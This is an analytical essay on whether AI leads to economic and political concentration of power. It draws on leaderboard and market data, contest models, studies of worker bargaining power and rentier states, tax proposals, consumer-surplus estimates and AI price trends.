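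*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a more general model of this kind. Developers divide investment between skills such as coding and mathematics, and try to beat each other's AI models as often as possible at the lowest cost. Gaps close if returns on investment diminish and if developers that trail in a skill improve fast enough relative to how far behind they are. Gaps can persist if the leader keeps outspending the others or stays better at turning money into progress.

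They then looked at data from LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Developers improved more in the skills where they were further behind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a skill, its next release gained nearly 5 points more. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the model in tenth place fell by 53%, and the gap to fiftieth place by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the top more than doubled, so the gaps didn't shrink just because leading developers released more models.

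A lead of 100 points on this scale means that people prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time. Many more developers therefore now have models that users prefer to the best one in more than a third of comparisons. That would matter a great deal to a shop choosing a customer-service chatbot. It is less informative about how well models do AI research or carry out cyberattacks, because most voters can judge which of two emails reads better but not which of two long proofs is correct. A leaderboard can become crowded at the top partly because voters can no longer tell the models apart. The leaderboard also leaves out models that developers keep private.

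Users have also spread out across developers. Raman and colleagues calculated the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Two developers with half the traffic each count as two, but if one has 90% and the other 10%, they count as 1.2. This effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter users can change models easily, so they are probably less loyal to a leading brand than people who use the same chatbot every day.

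Small differences in quality could still have produced a single winner if all buyers could identify the best model and had no reason to use another. A one-point lead would then win the whole market, and decisiveness would be close to infinite. One reason this hasn't happened is that developers have different strengths. Relative to their other scores, Anthropic was persistently weak in the leaderboard's English category, despite being strong overall, and Cohere did well in creative writing. A customer might reasonably pay for two models, which would keep both developers in business.

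### When a leader's investment helps its rivals

A leader's effort sometimes helps its followers unintentionally. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, distinguish two kinds of contest by what happens when the leader makes more effort. The follower's own effort becomes less effective under suppression and more effective under empowerment. They give the example of two firms competing for a patent. If patents are strong and the leader can keep its findings to itself, more research by the leader leaves the follower with fewer options. If knowledge leaks through imitation, licensing or staff who change jobs, the leader's research also improves the follower's.

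In their model, a side that invests *x* against *y* wins with probability

1/2 + (*x* − *y*)(*c* − *b*(*x* + *y*) + *axy*)

where *c* is the return to the first units of effort and *b* is how quickly that return falls. The number *a* determines how the two sides affect each other. Each extra unit from the leading side changes what the trailing side gains from its own next unit by −2*a*(*x* − *y*). A positive *a* therefore means suppression, a negative *a* means empowerment, and either effect gets stronger as the gap widens.

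Sorokin and Matros also show that the ratio formula produces suppression whatever the value of *m*. It can't represent a leader whose discoveries make its rivals more productive, so anyone who uses it for AI may exaggerate how easily leaders pull away. Their own model describes a single contest under fixed conditions rather than a race over years, so it can't show how long a lead would last.

AI has had features of both kinds. Korinek and Vipra write that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most developers quite freely published their research on how to design models. Google researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers have since become more secretive because competition is so intense. If they keep their methods secret, market pressure will have made leads last longer, as step 4 claims. But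 they have to sell their models to earn anything, and rivals can learn from what they sell.

### The frontier in late 2026

In late 2026, the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind. How decisive a lead of a few months is depends on the use. A law firm loses almost nothing by drafting leases with a model that is a few months old, but an army may not get the chance to catch up if a rival can find weaknesses in the army's computer systems a few months earlier.

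The frontier was more concentrated than the market just behind it. Figures from Stead and Hobbs on chips and computing capacity show that computing power was more concentrated still than the leaderboard or OpenRouter suggests. The industry can therefore be concentrated even when the leaderboard is crowded, because dozens of developers may compete for users while depending on the same few companies for the computing power to train their next model.

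### Companies that use AI

The best-known evidence on leads among companies that use AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024). Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson used workers' CVs to estimate how many AI specialists American companies employed between 2010 and 2018. Companies that invested more in AI grew faster, both in sales and in total staff. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff went with roughly 20% more growth in sales over the period. The gains went mainly to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

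Babina and her co-authors used differences in companies' ties to universities that trained many AI specialists to check that growing companies weren't simply hiring more of everyone. The results held. This is the strongest support for step 4 among companies that use AI, but it doesn't show that large companies squeezed out small ones. Most of the extra growth came from new products rather than lower costs, so customers were probably getting something they wanted.

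These companies also had to build much of their AI themselves, with their own specialists and data. A firm with 10 employees could hardly have done that in 2015, but today it can subscribe to the same language model as a bank. Early US Census Bureau figures suggest that this changed who uses AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), Kathryn Bonney and colleagues found that large firms used AI more, but that use did not rise steadily with firm size.

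For a more recent survey, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about AI. Around 70% of their firms used it, and younger and more productive firms used it most. Young firms may use it to challenge established ones, which would spread power, while productive firms may use it to pull further ahead. But over 80% of the firms said AI had not yet changed their employment or productivity. If they are right, AI can't have done much to concentrate their industries so far. The executives may have missed gains that were small or hard to separate from other changes, and most of them were describing AI that could do much less than today's agents.

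### The sellers in an arms race

The contest formula leaves out the company that sells AI to both sides. In the essay *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, describes AI arms races in many fields. Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases and then received more cases filed with AI's help. Academic journals are receiving floods of AI-written papers and are turning to AI to help review them. Any advantage is likely to be temporary, but both sides keep paying for AI. Schneier concludes that "the house always wins", meaning the companies that sell it.

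The formula shows why decisiveness matters to AI suppliers. Suppose two equal firms compete for clients worth £1 million in profit, and each can buy as much AI as it likes. Each firm stops buying when another pound spent on AI would win it less than a pound's worth of clients, which happens when each has spent *m*/4 of that profit. They spend £125,000 each if *m* is 0.5, £250,000 each if *m* is 1, and £500,000 each if *m* is 2. In the last case, the whole £1 million goes to their suppliers. The firms still have half the clients each, so an economist who looked only at their market shares would see no concentration.

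Whether AI developers keep this money depends on how much they compete with each other. When Korinek and Vipra were writing, the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. The money customers spent on AI passed through to companies that sold chips and computing power, which faced much less competition. Schneier lists these companies among the winners, along with developers. An arms race among users can therefore concentrate wealth even when developers compete fiercely, as long as some part of the supply chain has few sellers.

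Schneier thinks people who face an AI can use one too, and that governments can use competition law or provide public alternatives to corporate AI. His argument applies better to some uses than others. If a court and the people who file cases both use AI, their efforts may cancel out. But a hospital that pays for AI to read scans isn't in an arms race with its patients, so it gets something useful for its money.

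### What a crash might do

Suppliers can lose money too, if they spend more on data centres and models than customers will pay for. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He compares the danger to what happened after the railway busts of the nineteenth century.

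The largest technology companies would probably survive a loss of outside investment because they have other sources of income. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had funded much of their AI investment from their large existing profits, while developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise capital. Suppose two developers are equally good and each loses £5 billion a year. One belongs to a company that earns £50 billion a year from advertising, and the other is independent and has £5 billion in the bank. While investors are enthusiastic, the difference hardly matters. If they stop investing, the independent developer has one year left, and its rival can wait for it to run out of money and then buy its chips cheaply.

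A crash cuts off the outside money that lets a challenger keep spending however it did in the last round. Leads could then start to grow even if *m* in the formula had not changed, because only the winners would have anything to spend in the next round. The survivors would not necessarily have the best AI, since a company with a mediocre model and a profitable search engine might outlast one with an excellent model and large debts.

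Large technology companies have absorbed some rivals without a crash. In March 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, Microsoft hired the founders of the developer Inflection AI and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason for these deals. They also note that regulators thought the Inflection deal might be a disguised takeover, since Microsoft got most of what it would have gained by buying the company.

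*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, suggests that open-weight models could be a base for later innovation if the AI bubble bursts. Anyone who had downloaded a bankrupt developer's model could keep using it, whereas the developer's data centre would go to a single buyer. But open-weight models would gradually fall behind unless someone could still afford to train new ones.

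Regulators would have a difficult choice if a large technology company offered to buy a failing developer. Blocking the purchase would not save the developer, and its researchers might end up working for the large company anyway. To keep the number of frontier developers from falling, regulators would need to find another buyer that could fund further model training, at a time when few investors wanted to.

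## How economic advantage could become political power

A company that had most of the world's AI after a crash would still have to obey the law, and a government could still tax it or break it up. Step 5 of the argument is that economic advantage becomes political power anyway. Lobbying and campaign donations are the familiar route, but the writers who worry most about AI have a slower one in mind. Rulers and employers need many people to work, pay taxes and follow orders, so those people can ask for something in return. If AI did the work, people would have less to bargain with.

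Suppose a government has £100 billion a year to spend while its people work, and would have £20 billion if they all stopped. It would concede up to £80 billion to keep them working. Now suppose AI does most of the work and the economy has doubled. The government has £200 billion in a normal year, and a general strike would leave it with £190 billion. The country is much richer, but the most its government would concede to end the strike has fallen to £10 billion.

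Being needed gives workers bargaining power when they can stop work together and nobody can force them back. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers for most of their income, but the workers had no vote and almost no legal rights, because their owners could use violence to keep them working.

AI has not yet replaced work on anything like the scale in the example. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found no widespread displacement, although the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three views: AI hollows out jobs, gradually reshapes them, or creates new ones. It adds that all three could happen at once. Only the first would substantially weaken people's bargaining power.

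### Jobs that process information

Myerson starts from a division that the covid-19 pandemic exposed. People he calls networkers could work from home. They received texts, data and images over the internet, applied what they knew and sent something back. Caretakers had to go out to work because they looked after things that needed them there in person. Many networkers had well-paid jobs guiding decisions in large organisations. They were the lucky ones in the pandemic, but their work leaves digital records of how experts respond to information, and developers can train AI on those records.

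Nineteenth-century motors replaced human muscle, while electric circuits carried information quickly over long distances, which made people who could process it more useful. During the twentieth century, a much larger share of humanity came to work in the networks that run large organisations. These workers formed an educated middle class, and Myerson thinks its growth may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by doing their jobs and pushing people back towards local caretaking, while organisations grow larger and fewer people direct them.

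When a ministry needs 5,000 officials to run its benefits system, any of them might object to an unlawful order, leak it or resign. If it needed only 50, the minister could choose them for loyalty.

David Autor argues in a 2024 Noema essay that computers had already concentrated decisions among elite experts and automated a broad middle layer of clerical and production jobs. He hopes AI will do the opposite by letting more people do expert work. But he wrote before AI agents could finish long tasks alone, and their progress since then favours Myerson's view of jobs done entirely on a screen. Autor's hope is still reasonable for a nurse who uses AI to help with a diagnosis but has to examine the patient in person.

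Myerson also expects AI to weaken the reasons for educating people. If employers pay a smaller premium for human intelligence, students have less reason to spend years acquiring it. Employers may also prefer to invest in AI rather than train workers, because a newly trained employee can demand a higher wage. He therefore suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, especially in towns that lose many jobs at once. He also wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions and encourage higher safety standards even where governments don't impose them. He thinks the leading nations that adopt AI first should be the most cautious.

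The education subsidy would help people understand and criticise what large organisations do, but it wouldn't give those organisations much reason to hire them. If AI can do a £40,000 analyst's work for £5,000 a year, a free degree doesn't make up the £35,000 difference. Strong local government would protect bargaining power more directly. A mayor with a separate budget and electorate can refuse a president's request whether or not the city's voters have jobs.

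### The economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of influence in three parts of society. People influence each part deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but also because it needs them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

People are both workers and customers. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. Competition could break this link by pushing companies to replace people with AI. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment or suppliers, a company that has staff check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Investors will favour companies that can expand by copying software, which is quicker than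 training people. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety rules for staff, and few similar rules apply to AI.

Expecting automation can also help bring it about. Suppose students hear that AI will soon handle most translation, so few of them train as translators. Employers then have fewer translators to hire and more reason to use AI, even if it isn't quite as good. As less income goes to workers, firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy is growing quickly.

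Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped people gain education and political rights. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to invest in schooling, which helped lead to democracy about two generations later. AI could supply much of the revenue, surveillance and administration instead. A government that depended less on its people would risk less by ignoring them, and AI-controlled security forces would be less likely than human ones to refuse an order.

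Competition matters less in this step. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI because they fear falling behind other states, but they also give two reasons that would appeal even to a dictator with no foreign rivals: AI could make administration cheaper, and AI officials would not defy their superiors or build up power of their own.

Culture here includes beliefs and customs as well as art and media. Ideas have always competed for attention, but they needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI can now write songs, argue on social media and act as a friend or romantic partner. Because its work is cheap and can be tailored to each person, it may crowd out much of what people make. Once a lot of conversation passes through AI, anyone who avoids AI also misses that conversation.

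A political idea could spread through AI models partly because they can easily reproduce it, whether or not it benefits its followers. A chatbot personality has already spread this way, with little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. With a few lines of prompting, models from other companies can now behave like Sydney.

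People usually expect the state to protect workers from the market and voters to control the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that solving a problem in one part of society can move it to another. Suppose a household used to pay £8,000 a year in tax and receive £6,000 in benefits. After automation, it pays no tax and receives £20,000 in benefits. The government no longer needs anything from the household and can threaten to stop the payment.

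The paper supports this chain with examples and economic reasoning but doesn't estimate how likely or how fast each step would be. The economic step has the best support, since firms do adopt tools that cut costs. The other steps require governments and citizens to give up their influence without using the votes they still have.

### Oil revenue and democracy

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they already depend less than others on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what AI might do. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

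Some evidence for this comes from Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. But countries differ in many other ways, so in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past over a much longer period. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic.

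Norway had been a democracy for decades when oil companies found its first large field in 1969, and it remains one. It saves its oil revenue in a public fund, limits how much the government takes out each year, and continues to tax wages and purchases. Canada is also an oil-producing democracy. Trinidad and Tobago is a harder test because it is less wealthy and its government has relied heavily on oil and gas. It has still held competitive elections since independence in 1962. Venezuela held competitive elections for about four decades while depending on oil, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

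These countries show that a government can receive a lot of money from something other than its people's work and still answer to them. Norway had strong courts, strong parties and a free press before the oil money arrived, and many countries now adopting AI have them too. Who receives the money also seems to matter. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit. By that reasoning, AI profits would pose less of this particular danger if they stayed with private companies than if they went to a ruler.

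But Norway is only partly reassuring, because oil can pay for soldiers and nurses without replacing them. A strike by Norwegian teachers, nurses and engineers would still bring the country to a standstill. Even an absolute monarch with oil wealth needs police who will turn up and obey. AI might eventually both provide the revenue and do some of that work, and no oil state has been in that position.

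### Who might end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written by the LessWrong forum user nonplus and published in November by the research organisation Forethought, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI reliably does what those in charge of it intend. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance of both assumptions holding would get 11.5%, plus whatever risk they saw if the assumptions failed.

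Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, so rivalry between states matters more than rivalry between firms. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led only by company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

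These estimates are one author's judgements, and their ranges are wide. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the reasoning about governments is more useful than the exact percentages. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly argues that if a private company developed AI as capable as people, its government would begin with far more military and police power and could monitor the company. Size alone doesn't overcome that disadvantage, and 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns even 1% of world output.

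Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is more worried about companies. Cotra expects governments to need AI to defend themselves against attacks that use AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Every country's military could eventually depend on AI, and a government would then find it much harder to shut down its supplier. For now, a government could switch suppliers because the leading developers are within a few months of each other, but it would lose that option if one developer pulled far ahead.

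A wider group of experts also ranks the concentration of power among the most serious risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks and expected "power centralization" to be among the five most severe over the following five years, along with dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information.

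The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical precautions, only five stayed above 10%, including power centralization. Competitive races, defined in the study as hurried development that leads to unsafe systems, fell from 16.6% to below 10%. The experts therefore seem to doubt that measures to make a race safer would also do enough to spread power. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy around the world, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures are the panel's judgments and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

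### Votes and laws

People's political rights and influence don't depend only on their usefulness to employers. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies protect their pensions because retirees vote. Children and people too ill to work also have legal rights.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer one explanation of why rights can outlast the bargaining power that won them. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), they argue that elites often extended the vote because they feared revolt. A promise of higher spending might have placated people, but elites could break it once the threat of revolt had passed. The vote was more convincing because it gave people some power over later decisions too. On this account, people who already have the vote as AI advances start with an advantage that nineteenth-century workers had to fight for.

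Pensioners are still an imperfect comparison. Most workers expect to retire one day, and many have retired parents, so they have their own reasons to defend pensions. No democracy has yet had to protect a majority whose work its economy didn't need. Rights also need people to enforce them. A court can rule against a president, but it relies on officials to carry out the ruling.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limits have restrained American presidents even as their formal powers have grown, and that AI removes those limits. A president can't read every file or watch every official, so many decisions fall to people who may disagree with the president. AI that checked each decision against the president's wishes would leave these officials much less room to use their own judgment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*,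 Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even AI as capable as humans could run a bureaucracy without people. But a ruler could concentrate power by removing just enough of the officials who might object.

AI could also help voters. Page suggests that citizens could use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. That would make elections a better check on power, as long as voters could choose an agent that the government didn't control. Legislatures could also require a named official to approve certain decisions, such as an arrest or the loss of a benefit. This would preserve some chance that a person would refuse, though an official who had to approve 1,000 decisions a day would probably sign them with little review.

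### Taxes and ownership

Governments that lose income from taxes on wages can tax something else, and they may have to. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing work:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and *ε* reflects how strongly taxable work responds to tax. When *ε* is 0.5, taxes on work can raise at most 46% of national income if owners of capital receive 40% of income. That maximum falls to 18% if they receive 80%, and to about 5% if they receive 95%.

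Company profits are an obvious replacement, but multinationals can record them in low-tax countries by moving the ownership of their software there. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and that developers charge for. Under a 10% tax, a developer would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, wherever the developer kept its computers. Cloud companies would check the token counts, although people who run models on their own machines would be harder to tax.

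The proposal exempts AI that businesses use as an input, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that replaced its analysts with AI would therefore seem to owe no token tax on that AI, even though it had stopped paying tax on the analysts' wages. If customers still had money to spend on the bank's services, ordinary sales taxes would recover part of the lost revenue.

A successful tax would also change whom the government needed to please. Suppose 30 million workers each pay £10,000 a year, for a total of £300 billion. If one of them moves abroad, the government loses only £10,000. If five AI companies each pay £60 billion instead, the total is the same, but each company can threaten to take its £60 billion elsewhere. The government can still fund schools and hospitals, but the companies have gained bargaining power that the workers used to share. A tax on AI use would weaken the threat,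 because a company that moved its head office abroad would still owe the tax if it kept its customers in the country.

Spreading the ownership of AI companies would give people an income that didn't depend on their jobs. Ownership is now very uneven. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) cites a chart by Steven Rattner, a former adviser to President Obama, from the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, slightly more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households. That averages about $82 million per person, against $9,600 for each of those households. Divided equally among all American households, the shares would come to about $3,200 per household, so a scheme that provided a living would have to draw on far more than the holdings of one company's staff.

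Owning a share also brings less power than one might infer from wealth figures. Someone who owns one of a company's 100 million shares can't change what it does, and savers who invest through a pension fund usually leave the voting to its managers. Paying everyone equal dividends would make incomes more equal, but power might be just as concentrated if the same few executives still made the decisions.

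Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Alaskans had no shares of their own to sell and no direct vote on the fund's investments. But they could vote against Walker, who was trailing in the polls when he gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018.

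## Why markets also reward products that benefit many people

Alaskans depend on politicians for their share of the oil money. Defenders of markets expect most of the gains from AI to reach the public through better products and lower prices, without politicians having to decide to share them. If they are right, step 6 of the argument fails, because competition itself would work against concentration.

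Their case starts with market size. A company can make £1 billion by earning £1 million from each of 1,000 rich customers or £1 from each of a billion customers, so selling things that ordinary people want and can afford is a good way to get very rich. Success then attracts rivals, who push the price down towards cost, so the company has to invent something else to earn high profits again.

This reasoning applies to power as well as wealth. A company that depends on small payments from a billion people has to avoid offending very many of them, whereas one that depends on three government contracts only has to please a few officials. But this constraint is weak, because customers have no say in what the company does with its profits and can realistically threaten to leave only while another company sells something similar.

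### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate of how the gains from innovation are divided comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he concluded that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

Nordhaus compared productivity with prices and profits across the business economy outside farming, rather than following individual inventions. If a new method cuts costs by more than prices fall, the innovator keeps the difference as extra profit and buyers get the rest of the gain. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this profit shrank by about 20% a year as others copied them or came up with something better.

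Suppose an invention permanently saves the economy £100 million a year. The inventor keeps £7 million in the first year, £5.6 million in the second and less than £1 million by the tenth, while everyone else's gain rises towards the full £100 million. Future money is worth less than present money, and at a discount rate of 9% the inventor's profits are worth 2.2% of the total savings.

The estimate is an average, so a drug company with a strong patent may keep far more. It also treats productivity growth as the value of innovation, including growth from freely published science, which no company could have charged for. The data end in 2001, before online platforms became some of the world's largest companies.

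Even if the figure holds for AI, a small share of a very large gain can bring a lot of power. Suppose AI adds £10 trillion to the world's wealth. Innovators would get £220 billion, and the rest would come to an average of about £1,200 for each of the world's eight billion people. Most people would welcome £1,200, but it wouldn't help them influence a government, while a handful of companies with £220 billion could hire lobbyists and buy up rivals.

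### What AI is worth to its users

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans roughly $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, according to their *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The leading sellers' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion. In his slides, Collis bases the estimate on 82.3 million users gaining an average of $98 a month, and concludes that about 93% of the gains went to consumers.

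That percentage treats all revenue as the sellers' gain, but sellers also had costs, so their true share was smaller, and some were losing money. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, suggests that providers price AI to put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. Part of the consumer surplus is therefore a subsidy from investors, who will eventually want a return.

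Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measure the surplus by asking people who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person gets one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists then calculate an average value from how many users would keep AI at each price. It was $124.50 a month in March 2026. With 115 million American users, the total came to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The latest figure, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so all of the growth since then has come from new users.

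The median user, by contrast, would have given up AI for a month for about $11. The average is much higher, at $124.50, in large part because about 12% of users turned down even $500. The calculation counts each of them as valuing AI at $500, so they contribute $60 of the average, or nearly half. Some of them may have refused because they didn't take the offer seriously. The blogger stevenc81 calculates that the median would imply a total of only $16 billion, and after several corrections prefers about $25 billion. The median is a better guide to what a typical user would lose, but it understates the total because it ignores how much the keenest users gain.

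The estimate may be too high for other reasons. The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually fond of technology. But it could also be too low. It counts no more than $500 for any user and includes only users aged 18 to 64. People may also forget about the AI built into search engines and customer service. Giving up AI for a year might be more than 12 times as bad as giving it up for a month.

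The survey also asks each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, which can greatly affect the answer. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of social media, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok while other students kept it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to give it up. Someone looking for work might likewise refuse $100 to go without AI because other applicants use it to send out hundreds of applications. If all applicants stopped using it, that person might lose very little, and employers would have fewer applications to read.

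The surplus leaves out externalities such as the employers' time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count wider harms or benefits, such as addiction, lost expertise or faster scientific discovery. If an applicant gains $30 from AI and the extra applications cost employers $50 to handle, the survey records a $30 gain, although the applicant and employers together are $20 worse off.

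Consumer surplus measures welfare rather than power, and a large surplus can be a sign of dependence. A company that controlled all AI could demand a great deal from someone who would have to be paid $500 to go without it for a month. At present, users are protected because they can switch tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and suggest that the average user could easily replace one tool with another. If all these tools had the same owner, the $172 billion surplus would measure how much value that owner could threaten to take away.

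### Falling prices

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. About a quarter of the Americans in the March survey had a paid subscription, which would leave some 86 million users without one. The share who pay is probably much lower worldwide. According to stevenc81, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and about 50 million of them paid.

Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, and token prices have fallen very fast. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of 2023's best AI had dropped about a thousandfold. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the prices of achieving fixed scores on six tests and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score.

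Prices per token can exaggerate the saving, because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *The Price of Progress* by calculating the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of better technology. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should already be close to cost, and further falls should come mostly from technology. On difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. On mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold a year among all models and 4.7-fold among open-weight ones. This suggests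 that shrinking profit margins explain little of the fall in science and more of it in mathematics, though the uncertainty is large. Better algorithms seem to have mattered most. Chips also improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that their performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023.

So most of the fall in costs came from technology, but competition affects who gets the saving. Suppose the cost of a task falls from £6 to £2. If several companies offer the same service, the price will fall to a little over £2. Now suppose there is only one seller, and the most that each potential customer would pay is spread evenly between £0 and £10. The most profitable price falls only from £8 to £6, so the seller keeps half the saving on each sale.

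Meanwhile, the best AI has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because each improvement required much more computing. Suppose a task cost £10 last year with the best model. The same quality now costs £1 or £2, but using today's best model costs between £30 and £180. A student with £10 can do more than last year, but can no longer afford the model a bank uses. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, access to the best AI may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets.

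Everyone can therefore gain while the gap widens, and for many purposes the gap does no harm. Demirer and colleagues found that people who used AI for translation or role-play mostly chose models well below the frontier, and a cheap translation does not become less useful when somebody else has a better one. But the gap can do harm in a dispute. A tenant with a free chatbot can write a much better letter of complaint than before and still lose more often if the landlord's AI has checked every clause of the lease and every similar case.

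### The spread of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the main source of cheap AI for businesses. Demirer and colleagues found them about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability. During 2025, the number of companies selling access to AI models on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90. Most of the new sellers served open-weight models, and more than 20 companies offered some of the same ones. In a Bloomberg test quoted by the blog DSHR (2026), seven AI models built a website for an imaginary coffee company. The two best were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which cost $11.99.

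Yet open-weight models consistently had less than 30% of the traffic that Demirer and colleagues studied, and their share fell after August 2025. Frank Nagle estimates, according to MIT Sloan, that buyers could save about $25 billion a year, in a market of more than $35 billion, by switching to open models wherever these would serve them better. He doesn't subtract the cost of switching, which might use up much of that saving. He also estimates, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that buyers would spend between $350 million and $1.23 billion more if open models disappeared, so most of the possible benefit was still unrealised.

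Traffic figures miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated this use, and their Republican chairs published the results in November 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

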